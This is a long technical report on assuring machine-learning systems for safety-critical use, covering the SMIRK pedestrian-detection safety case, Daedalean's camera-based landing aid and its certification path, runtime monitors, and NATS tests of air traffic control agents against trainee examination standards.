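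The same tables show that the autoencoder removed 307 false positives within 80 metres but also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians. This raised the number of images with missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

| Result on verification data | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
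| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The trade-off could still be worthwhile, because the autoencoder removed 93% of the false positives and lost less than 2% of the correct detections, and most objects in front of a car on a real road are not pedestrians. But about 2,550 of the 2,762 lost detections, or 92%, were of a male road worker, one of three human figures in the verification data. The other two were a woman in business clothes and a child. The proportion of the road worker's images that SMIRK missed rose from 0.08% to 3.8%.

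The autoencoder was probably working as intended. It had trained on people in casual and business clothes, and a road worker looks different. A check that rejects unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones, will also reject people who look unfamiliar, and people who work on roads need this system more than most. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly, so mistakenly rejecting a person in a single image could stop the car from braking for them at all. Borg and colleagues do not discuss the road worker's results, although they require SMIRK to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

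The last row of the table contains a contradiction. Under the written requirement, SMIRK may miss a pedestrian in at most one image in 99% of five-image sequences. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the test report allows 3%. With the autoencoder, 2.3% failed, so SMIRK passed the test without meeting the written requirement. One of the two limits may be a misprint, but the conclusion that SMIRK meets every requirement holds only if 3% is the correct one.

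The network had another weakness that is not visible in the average scores. In the internal test data, it found 78% of pedestrians who were only partly visible at the edge of the image, and 76% with the autoencoder. These 778 images made up less than 1% of the data but accounted for 169 of the network's 191 misses. They matter because a pedestrian who steps into the road from the side first appears at the edge of the image. The team recorded the problem in its log of erroneous behaviour but set no separate pass mark for such cases.

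### The braking tests

The team then tested the whole system in the simulator. It varied six features of each scene with a pedestrian, such as the person's appearance, direction and speed, which gave 2,430 possible combinations. It reduced these to 25 by pairwise testing, a common technique that aims to include every pair of values at least once. For example, at least one test should combine a child with a fast car, but no test has to combine a child, a fast car and a long distance. The technique works well if most failures depend on one or two features, but it can miss failures that depend on three.

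Even by that standard, 25 tests are too few. Six kinds of pedestrian and five directions of movement make 30 pairs, and each test can cover only one. The published list covers 21 of them. Some of the missing pairs may make no sense from certain starting points, since a person walking along the verge will not be hit, but a child in the middle of the road could run straight towards the car. Only one of the 25 tests has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it ended in a collision.

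SMIRK braked in all 25 scenes and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about three before hitting the pedestrian. In the other, the pedestrian was running towards the car and started 20 metres away, which left about a second to brake. The car hit her at 15.99 metres per second, having started at 16. A second of hard braking should slow a car by several metres per second, and the safety case does not explain why this one barely slowed.

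Both collisions count as passes because the tests check only whether SMIRK started to brake. That criterion follows from the top requirement, which covers when to brake, not whether anyone gets hurt. Testing whether braking starts in time is reasonable, because no braking system can prevent every collision. But a car can meet this requirement and still hit someone at 58 km/h, so SMIRK also needs another requirement, for instance on the speed at impact.

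SMIRK also correctly ignored the shapes in all 13 scenes that contained one. It passed all 38 tests again after the team randomly changed the numerical settings by up to 10%, but these repeats add little independent evidence because they closely resemble the originals.

All of this happened in one simulator. All human figures shared one radar signature, and all shapes shared a simplified one. Borg and colleagues had earlier found that very similar driving tests can give considerably different results in different simulators. Despite their article's title, they warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

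The process also lacks a final signature. Borg and colleagues report that the industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. To avoid a legal deadlock, the project largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what. Infotiv's engineers tested the model independently, but three of the article's authors, from the two organisations that had developed the model, decided that the main system tests had passed.

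### New guidance and cars that take instructions

When the SMIRK project began, carmakers had no standard specifically for AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle. ISO 21448, which the team used in draft, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, as when a detector mistakes a cone for a person. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements both with guidance on AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

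Some newer driving systems also take instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model combines camera images with a passenger's words and produces driving commands and an explanation of them. The passenger can then create hazards, for example by telling the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build safety cases for cars that take instructions, and applies it to SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator. The paper lists nine ordinary situations, such as overtaking and stopping at a junction, and considers what would happen in each if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. It also considers what should happen when the car obeys a safe one, which a normal hazard analysis leaves out. A car that refused every instruction would avoid the hazards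 of obeying dangerous ones, but it would be useless and could get stuck in traffic. The paper therefore develops two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

This extension is sensible but at an early stage. The hazard analysis lists rejecting dangerous instructions as one of SimLingo's functions but doesn't specify what share it must reject. Nine situations also cannot represent everything a passenger might say, a problem the Catapult also had with its inspection robot. Whether an instruction is dangerous often depends on timing, since "overtake" may be safe now and fatal three seconds later.

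The procedure for completing the argument also illustrates a common complaint about safety cases. Those who follow it start with the claim that the system is safe, divide this into smaller claims, and search the system's documents for evidence to support each one. The procedure has no separate step for seeking evidence against these claims.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had misjudged the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

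Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on 27 versions of a program, generalized the argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson recommends that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

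Size makes both problems worse. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control safety case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers must search all of this to find the argument, and some end up commenting on the presentation instead.

SMIRK's operating domain is very narrow, yet it still required what Borg and colleagues call a large safety case. The safety case is unusually candid, but it has traces of both faults. Borg and colleagues explain that they included one data requirement, for examples with and without pedestrians, mainly to match earlier work and to forestall questions from assessors. That requirement is directly relevant to ghost braking, yet it is missing from the table that links data requirements to safety requirements. The treatment of the autoencoder looks more like confirmation bias. The project existed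 largely to develop this kind of check, and its report on the verification data discusses the fall in false positives at length but passes over the rise in missed pedestrians.

Defenders of safety cases have three main replies. One is that somebody with no stake in the result should attack the argument. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people closest to the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases". But this independence only helps if the challenger questions the right things. Infotiv's engineers were separate from the model's developers, but they checked SMIRK against the pass marks they were given.

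A second reply is to write doubts into the argument. Goal Structuring Notation now has symbols for "defeaters", which are reasons to reject a claim. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support. For example, a reviewer could enter the road worker's 3.8% figure against the claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever they look like. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt how well the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is correct. The false-positive rate of 0.42% was correct, for example, but it was a poor measure of ghost braking because 96% of the images contained a pedestrian. The team would then have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as residual risk.

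The third reply is to measure confidence, as the SMIRK team did when it inspected its requirements. Several reviewers read the document separately, and the team used the overlap between their findings to help estimate how much work remained. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and ten are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, so the 15 are probably about half of all the problems, and the total is about 30. Together the reviewers have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both overlook the same difficult problems, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

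Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply the same idea to test results by keeping a separate account for each driving situation. If a detector finds r people and misses s, their estimate of the chance that it finds the next one is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

and the uncertainty attached to it is 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. They tried this on a newer detector than SMIRK's, using photographs of real roads. Over all conditions it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, an estimate of 0.65 with almost no uncertainty. In fog at dawn or dusk it found five and missed 17. The estimate there is 0.25, and the uncertainty is about 1,000 times greater.

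The overall figure does not show that the detector was much worse in fog, or that the evidence about fog was so thin. With 22 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 8% and 45%. Reporting each situation separately shows engineers where to collect more data and where to forbid the system from operating in the meantime. This depends on sorting each image into the right situation. Herd and colleagues found that even a few clear-weather images wrongly filed under fog made the fog results look noticeably better. The method also cannot reveal a situation that nobody thought to list. SMIRK's results were already divided by sex, age, distance and speed, but not by clothing, so the road worker's figures were listed under "male pedestrians".

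### Do safety cases work?

Leveson complained in 2011 that most writing on safety cases offered opinions or instructions and no data on whether safety cases work. Their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes, because whole industries adopted them after disasters, usually together with new regulators, equipment and management. Major accidents are also too rare for a firm to compare its record with and without a safety case.

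SMIRK shows that a team can complete the AMLAS process without York's staff doing the work, although the York group gave the team a workshop. Paterson and colleagues cite other complete or partial uses, including a wildfire alert system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis, and say their evaluation is still in progress. These examples show that the method is feasible, but not that it makes products safer than ordinary good engineering would.

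SMIRK also supports the claim that a safety case helps outsiders find mistakes. Readers can see the mismatch between 99% and 97%, the missing pairs of test conditions and the road worker's results because Borg and colleagues published their requirements, tests and results in a form that can be compared. A company that released only the headline figures would have revealed none of these. But few people have time to make such comparisons in a 500-page document.

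### Language models as reviewers

One option is to have a language model review the safety case. In a 2025 trial, Yu and colleagues asked four models to review four safety or security cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for a lane-keeping system. The four criteria were whether the argument was understandable, used the notation correctly, was complete enough, and could withstand criticism. With three styles of instruction and five repeats, the trial produced 960 reviews.

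The models were sometimes helpful. DeepSeek-R1 identified that the infusion pump's safety case claimed to have dealt with the danger of overdose but offered no evidence, and it suggested suitable tests. Detailed instructions helped a great deal. Given only a short request, the models produced comments that were mostly too general to be useful.

The models were worse at judging quality. Each graded the cases from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors), and the average grades were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75. But the models' agreement on individual cases was close to chance, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A firm could therefore get a better or worse grade by switching models.

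All four also made things up, for example by referring to parts of the argument that did not exist. They sometimes failed to list every duplicated label, even when told to. A few lines of conventional software could list them all without error, so firms should probably not use language models for such checks at all.

In the trial, one of the researchers rated how informative, accurate and useful each review was. These ratings cannot show what share of the real flaws the models found, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in the four cases. Researchers could learn more by planting known errors in a sound safety case and counting how many the models and human experts each caught. SMIRK's safety case would suit this, since the complete argument is public and the errors could include subtle ones, such as a test that applies a looser limit than the requirement.

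Much stronger models have since replaced the four in the trial, so these results probably understate what a language model could do now. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. A newer model may need less correction, but a firm will need evidence of its error rate before relying on it as an independent challenger.

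## Preparing a neural network landing aid for aviation certification

A company that wants to install a neural network in an aircraft needs a regulator's approval, unlike SMIRK's developers, whose system brakes only a simulated car. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, relies on line-by-line reviews that make little sense for a neural network. Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, worked with regulators on an alternative.

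Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published their first joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, in March 2020. It proposed a development process for neural networks and illustrated it with a camera-based landing aid. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) extended the process to aircraft hardware, using a system that spots other aircraft as the example. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) applied the process to the landing aid in a year-long project with the FAA. They wrote for Daedalean, so the company was assessing its own product, although FAA staff watched the test flights.

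### How the landing aid works

The system's only outside sensor is a camera on the aircraft. It gives pilots of small aircraft guidance like that of an instrument landing system, which uses radio signals sent from the ground. It could serve as a backup when GPS fails or someone interferes with the signal. Balduzzi and colleagues cite EASA figures showing that 41% of accidents involving small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing.

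The camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second. One neural network looks for runways, and conventional software follows each runway from one image to the next. Once the pilot or the flight plan has specified a runway, the system crops the image to that runway and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network then estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its two sides.

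Conventional software performs the remaining steps. A formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway, using the runway's width from a database. Without the width, the system could not distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further away. A filter then smooths the results using a model of how an aircraft moves as it descends, and the display shows how far the aircraft is from the correct path.

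The operating domain covers daytime approaches in clear weather to hard, marked runways that are in the database. The aircraft must be between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway (about 0.6 to 3.7 km), on a descent path of 2.5 to 8 degrees and less than 5 degrees to either side. The sun must be more than 5 degrees above the horizon, and visibility must be at least 4 km. The final 0.3 nautical miles and the touchdown are outside the domain, so the pilot must complete the landing without the system.

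### What the test flights found

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carried the system on two flights to airfields on Florida's Atlantic coast. Balduzzi and colleagues count 18 approaches in their summary but plot 20 in their appendix. The system was a prototype, and its out-of-distribution detection was off because Daedalean had not finished that feature.

The first approach was to a runway that had appeared in the training data. The system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles out and agreed with GPS to within 0.3 degrees for most of the way. GPS was the only reference available, and Balduzzi and colleagues assume it could be 10 metres off. When the pilot deliberately made hard turns on other approaches, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The onboard computer could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds.

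The team also tried a runway at Vero Beach that the networks had never seen. Two of the four approaches went well. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to track the right one. Its estimates were so uncertain that it gave no guidance, which is a safe way to fail as long as a pilot is flying. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

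On the evening flight, the system worked despite severe glare at another unfamiliar runway but slightly underestimated the aircraft's distance and height. The database had the runway's width slightly wrong, so the error would have occurred even if both networks had been perfect. As the light faded, the system engaged later on each approach, and for the final landing it did not engage at all. FAA pilots reported that they could see a runway that the system did not detect. Approaches after sunset were outside the operating domain, so they do not count as failures to meet the requirements, but pilots need to know that the camera system may stop detecting a runway while they can still see it.

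Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. They give a plausible cause for each failure, but the flights provide little statistical evidence. Even 18 independent approaches without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 15%.

### Learning assurance and its W-shaped process

EASA's substitute for line-by-line software checks, called learning assurance, requires the developer to justify the data, the training and the measured performance of the finished model.

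Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through tests to the requirements. Learning assurance turns the V into a W because the team verifies the model twice, once after training it on a development computer and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer.

| Step | What the team does | Evidence due |
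|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derives the network's requirements from those of the aircraft system | Reviewed requirements, traced to the system's; a plan for certifying the learned parts |
| Data management | Defines the operating domain, then collects and labels images from it | Separate data for training, internal testing and verification; a report on how well they cover the domain |
| Learning process management | Chooses measures, targets and candidate models before training | Training design document; standards for the model |
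| Model training | Trains and compares models | Repeatable record of every experiment; proof that no verification data leaked in |
| Learning process verification | Tests the chosen model on the verification data | Results; analysis of the worst errors; estimate of performance on new data |
| Model implementation | Converts the model for the aircraft's computer | The network's structure and weights as a controlled file; record of the conversion |
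| Inference model verification and integration | Repeats the tests on that computer, with the surrounding software | Results on the aircraft hardware; measurements of speed and memory use |
| Independent data and learning verification | Checks that developers used the data as planned | Review of the verification data and their coverage |
| Requirements verification | Checks the finished component against its requirements | Results for each requirement |

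Much of this resembles AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's developers followed, which also involves repeating the tests on the final hardware. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that the performance shown in development is maintained on the aircraft's computer.

Balduzzi and colleagues say the landing-aid project was the first practical use of the W-shaped process, but they completed only part of the process. Their requirements are specific enough to test. For example, the second network must identify runways in images with a brightness between 30 and 140 and a sharpness above 4.5, and ordinary software can measure both.

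Daedalean collected more than 200,000 real images at 14 airports and added over 30,000 synthetic ones. A trained person needs about 20 seconds to label an image, so the real images took roughly 1,100 hours to label. The company stores each set of files with its own digital fingerprint and the fingerprints of the files it came from. An engineer can therefore trace a trained model back to the original flight recordings and check that nobody has altered them.

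To measure coverage, the team divided the range of possible aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and found images in about 700 of them. Most of the empty cells represent dangerous flying, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The gap is understandable, but a pilot who has drifted into such a position may need guidance more than most. The team also had too few images of bad weather, very wide runways and deserts.

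The largest gap is in the first verification, for which the team prepared no verification data. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the system was still in design and that preparing the data would have taken too much time and money. They used the internal test data instead. Developers had already used that data to choose between models, so the results probably look better than they would on fresh images.

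Even so, the second network's errors in the tests were larger on a runway missing from the training data, and they were biased in one direction. Balduzzi and colleagues infer that the network had memorised some features of the runways it trained on. This is a serious problem for a product that has to work at any suitable runway in its database, and 14 airports may be too few to solve it.

They also blurred small patches of each image to see which parts affected the network's output. The horizon and the runway's edges and corners mattered most. This is reassuring, but as with the Catapult's bolt detector, a network can rely on the right part of an image and still measure it wrongly.

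The second round of verification could not produce the evidence that certification requires, because the test aircraft used a commercial graphics processor and Daedalean had not written the flight software to meet DO-178C. Graphics processors are hard to certify. Cima and colleagues discuss the difficulties in an appendix that, according to EASA, remained confidential until January 2024.

### How many images an error rate needs

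Learning assurance depends on estimating how well a model will perform on images that nobody has tested. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how far its true error rate is likely to be from the measured one. One of the simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose testers mark each of n independent images as right or wrong. If p is the true error rate and q is the measured one, the chance that they differ by at least a margin ε is limited by

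P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the testers set ε to 0.01 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. This gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,400.

If the network is wrong on 3% of 18,400 independent images, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that its true error rate is between 2% and 4%. The bound works for any model, and testers can calculate it without looking inside the network.

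At six images a second, the landing aid's camera takes 18,400 images in 51 minutes. But consecutive images, like the driving frames that Patel and Jung studied, are not independent. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the second network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images. The 51 minutes of video are therefore equivalent to about 1,000 independent images, which increases the margin from one percentage point to about four. The testers would need more than 15 hours of video, or about 600 approaches of 90 seconds each, to reduce it to one point again.

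Even 600 approaches would not be enough if they were all to the same few runways. If an unusual marking causes the network to make an error, the error will recur on every approach to that runway. When testing a claim about unfamiliar runways, all the approaches to one runway therefore count as roughly one sample, and the world does not have enough suitable runways to set aside 18,400 for testing.

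Balduzzi and colleagues calculate narrower limits for the landing aid by assuming that its errors follow a bell curve. They also assume they have a million independent verification images that give the same results as their internal tests, which they acknowledge is optimistic. They left out one runway because the landing aid's errors on it were biased. Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and labeling them would take 20 people about six weeks. If errors last three seconds, the million images would be equivalent to about 56,000 independent ones. The calculation is useful for demonstrating the method, but it does not guarantee how the product will perform.

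Correlation makes an even bigger difference to the chance of several errors in a row. Suppose the first network misses the runway in 10% of images and the tracking software gives up after ten consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, Balduzzi and colleagues put the chance of losing the runway during five minutes of tracking at about 1.6 in ten million. If instead each three-second block of images has a 10% chance of being missed entirely, the system will almost certainly lose the runway at least once in the 100 blocks that make up five minutes. Real misses probably fall between these extremes, and Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete assessment would have to include the correlation.

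Aviation can require a catastrophic failure rate as low as one in a billion per flight hour, and none of these figures is close to that. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples, so estimating a rate to within one in a billion would take nearly two billion billion samples. A test with no failures would need about three billion, which is still impractical.

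### Designing the aircraft around the network's errors

Since tests can't show that the network is reliable enough for the most dangerous tasks, engineers try to give it a less dangerous one. Balduzzi and colleagues compare two versions of the landing aid in their hazard analysis. If the system advises a pilot who can see the runway, wrong guidance without a warning is a "major" failure, and the guidance software needs level C assurance. If the system steers an aircraft with no pilot, the same error could fly the aircraft into the ground, so the software needs level A.

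The lower rating depends on the pilot noticing the error. To help with this, the display draws the network's outline over the camera image. If the outline fits the runway, that suggests the six numbers behind it are right, and the pilot can check the fit without knowing how the network works. But the outline can fit perfectly while the distance is wrong, as happened on the evening flight, when the database had the wrong runway width.

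Balduzzi and colleagues expect pilots to spot "erratic behaviour" by looking outside. A steady error is harder to notice than an erratic one, and automation bias could affect pilots as it could affect engine inspectors. The published analysis relies on pilots noticing errors in time but includes no test of this, such as introducing small, steady errors in a flight simulator.

The aircraft also needs a fallback. If a pilot is aboard, the pilot can land visually. An aircraft without a pilot needs another landing system or must abandon the approach, and either option requires a runtime monitor that detects when the network should no longer be relied on.

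Daedalean designed several monitors. Some are conventional programs that check the image's brightness and contrast, or use a rough position from another system such as GPS to confirm that the aircraft is inside the operating domain. Another uses four copies of the second network, which have the same design but started training from different random weights. Each copy estimates the uncertainty of its own output. The monitor rejects the image if the copies' uncertainty is too high or their outputs differ too much.

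The team tested this last monitor on images in which the first network had wrongly reported a runway. At the chosen setting, the monitor apparently accepted about 96% of real runway images, and about 1.4% of the images it accepted contained no runway. (Balduzzi and colleagues define these two measures differently, but only this reading fits how the figures change with the setting.) The real runways it rejected were very distant, very close or hard to see. The result is promising for an advisory display but far short of what a pilotless aircraft would need. The four copies also learned from the same images, so they may all be confidently wrong together, much like Knight and Leveson's programs.

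Arguably, then, the design has only moved the burden of proof from the network to the monitor. Daedalean's hazard analysis supports this view, because a complete loss of monitoring could be catastrophic without a pilot, so the monitor needs level A assurance too.

A monitor's task can be much easier than the network's because it does not have to find the runway in an image. It might only have to compare the network's position estimate with one from a separate sensor and raise an alarm if they differ by more than a fixed amount. Engineers can write that as a short conventional program and check every line under DO-178C.

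Combining the network with a monitor also reduces how reliable each must be. Suppose the network gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those errors. If the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does, dangerous guidance gets past it on one approach in ten million. Testers could check the network's error rate with about 3,000 independent approaches.

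This reply works only if the monitor has independent information. A line-by-line review can show that a program compares two positions correctly, but not that the positions don't share an error. If the network's position and the monitor's reference both relied on the same faulty runway database, they could agree and both be wrong. GPS would normally be a good independent reference, but one purpose of the landing aid is to replace GPS when it fails. The monitor would then need other sensors, such as a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

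### Where the rules stood in late 2026

Regulators broadly agree with this approach, but they have not yet turned it into a settled set of rules. EASA planned to publish guidance first and then base regulations on it. Its first guidance, in April 2021, covered AI that assists people, and a later edition also covers systems with a larger role. EASA also managed a two-year project to find concrete ways for developers to meet its learning-assurance objectives. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (May 2026) still described the guidance from EASA and the FAA as fragmented, exploratory and often limited to uses with little autonomy. A developer can use EASA's guidance to prepare an application, but following it doesn't guarantee approval.

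The industry standard that should fill part of this gap is late. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart, SAE International, have worked together on AI since 2019. Their machine learning standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025. That same August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the publication target. In June 2026, EUROCAE's annual report still listed the standard as under development. By October, the target had moved to 31 December.

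After publishing the standard, EUROCAE plans to release supporting information in June 2027, along with a study of how the standard applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Daedalean's networks do not depend on that study because they learned from labelled images.

In the United States, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service and needs additional oversight. Its continuing research on landing systems includes *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), published in July, which examines how to justify a learned system at level A and finds that more work is necessary. A month earlier, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) described continuing uncertainty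 about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

A separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, oversees British military aircraft. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) took effect on 10 October 2025 and gives manufacturers guidance on AI that could affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It recommends that early projects train a model on large, high-quality datasets, freeze it before installation and use it only within a defined operating domain. Conventional safety monitors should limit what the whole system can do, and designers should make safety depend on the AI as little as practicable.

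For certified aircraft, the manufacturer must propose an assurance approach and get the authority's agreement. The authority refers manufacturers to EASA's guidance, AMLAS and the work on ED-324, but does not treat compliance with any of them as sufficient. It says nobody can test an AI system in all foreseeable conditions, so the safety case must acknowledge that the system may behave unexpectedly. It also warns that systems which adapt during use would be very hard to certify. For drones that do not need certification, it suggests measures such as manual overrides and "kill" switches.

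### What a manufacturer can get approved

A manufacturer has the best chance of certifying a fixed network in a limited role, with a pilot or a conventional system able to take over. Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet DO-178C at level D, and the same group has since shown that conventional methods can reach level C for a system that classifies runway signs. For anything more demanding, the manufacturer has to agree with its regulator case by case on what evidence is needed, preferably before it collects the data.

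Daedalean's landing aid fits this description in its advisory form, but it would still need proper verification data, a finished monitor and suitable hardware. The company had planned to certify its landing guidance at level C in 2023. No public record shows that it received the certificate.

ED-324 has not yet been published, so a manufacturer can't use it to justify its network, and no regulator has a standard process for approving a network that continues to learn in flight. There is also no established way to certify a neural network at level A, which the autonomous version of the landing aid would require. A firm that wants to sell such a system would have to show that a conventional monitor and backup can prevent a crash whenever the network is wrong. If the firm starts collecting evidence now, it may have to redo some of that work once the final standard is published.

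## Testing an air traffic control agent against the standard for human trainees

Regulators certify aircraft equipment but license air traffic controllers, who must first complete courses and pass examinations. An AI agent that did a controller's job could in principle take the same examinations. In 2025, NATS, the company that controls much of the UK's airspace, tested two research prototypes this way, and neither passed.

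### From a course for people to a test for software

Controllers give pilots instructions, called clearances, to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Controllers' existing software warns of possible conflicts between aircraft but does not suggest what to do. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, develops agents that choose the clearances, so far only for simulated aircraft.

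*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) argues that 50 years of research has produced little automation of controllers' decisions, partly because academics simplify the task to suit their techniques. The project therefore took its definition of the task from the college where NATS trains controllers. New trainees take a five-month course based on requirements from the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional block of airspace, or sector, and then take examination exercises they have not seen before.

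The project's version for software is called Machine Basic Training. Over a year, the team held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which of the course's objectives to keep. The course marks six competencies, and the team kept four of them, which were safety, controlling, planning and coordination. It left out communication and "human factors", which includes a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

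These choices make the test easier. The agent sends its clearances as text in a fixed format, so it never has to check whether a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. It can instruct several aircraft at once, whereas a controller has to speak to one pilot at a time. The exercises also specify the height at which each aircraft must leave the sector, and the agent does not have to negotiate with controllers of neighbouring sectors.

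### The simulator and the marking

The agents take the test in BluebirdDT, a simulation of the airspace around London and beyond that draws on records of more than 20 million flights. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) explains that BluebirdDT normally varies how aircraft climb and descend, to match the variation in real flights. For the test, it copies the college's simulator instead, so that each exercise contains the conflicts its designers intended.

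To check the copy, the team replayed the clearances from 46 trainee sessions and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. Instructors said that differences of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change the conflicts. In the three examination exercises, 92% to 100% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the team checked the others by hand. The agents therefore faced much the same traffic as human trainees.

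Each exercise lasts 30 minutes. An instructor watches and writes a report that grades each competency from "fully achieved" to "not achieved". A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The rules set no maximum number of errors. A single small error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but repeating it may.

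Because the grades depend heavily on judgement, the team also tested whether instructors agree with each other. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recordings, some of trainees and some of agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), far higher than for randomly shuffled grades, and it was no worse for agents than for trainees. Individual instructors still differed enough to justify having an assessor review their reports.

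### How the two agents scored

Hawk follows rules that the team wrote after interviewing controllers and studying training material. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and repeatedly adjusts the plans to find safe, efficient routes. Neither learned its behaviour from training data, so the results do not show how a neural network would perform.

| Competency | What the agent has to do | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
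|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep aircraft apart and make sure they will stay apart | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Direct aircraft effectively, allowing for their performance | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Find conflicts early and prepare for later traffic | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Hand over aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

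Aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and both agents achieved this in the assessments that Carvell and colleagues quote. The safety failures concerned another requirement for trainees, ensuring separation, which means giving clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more and the wind or the pilot's response differs from the forecast.

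Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another that will cross its path. An agent may calculate that the first will be safely above the second when they cross, and it will be right if the aircraft climbs as fast as predicted. A trained controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two had passed. The assessor found that Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and issued one unsafe clearance. No aircraft came too close to another, so counting such incidents would not have revealed these errors, which is a strong argument for having experts assess the agent.

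Falcon's low mark for controlling is harder to interpret, because some of its solutions may have been unfamiliar rather than dangerous. Carvell and colleagues say Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods the college teaches. Familiar methods still have some safety value, because a person who takes over from the agent needs to understand its plan quickly.

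Speed was also a problem. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the examination in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon attributes this to processing power rather than the agent's logic, but the agent would also have to keep up with real traffic.

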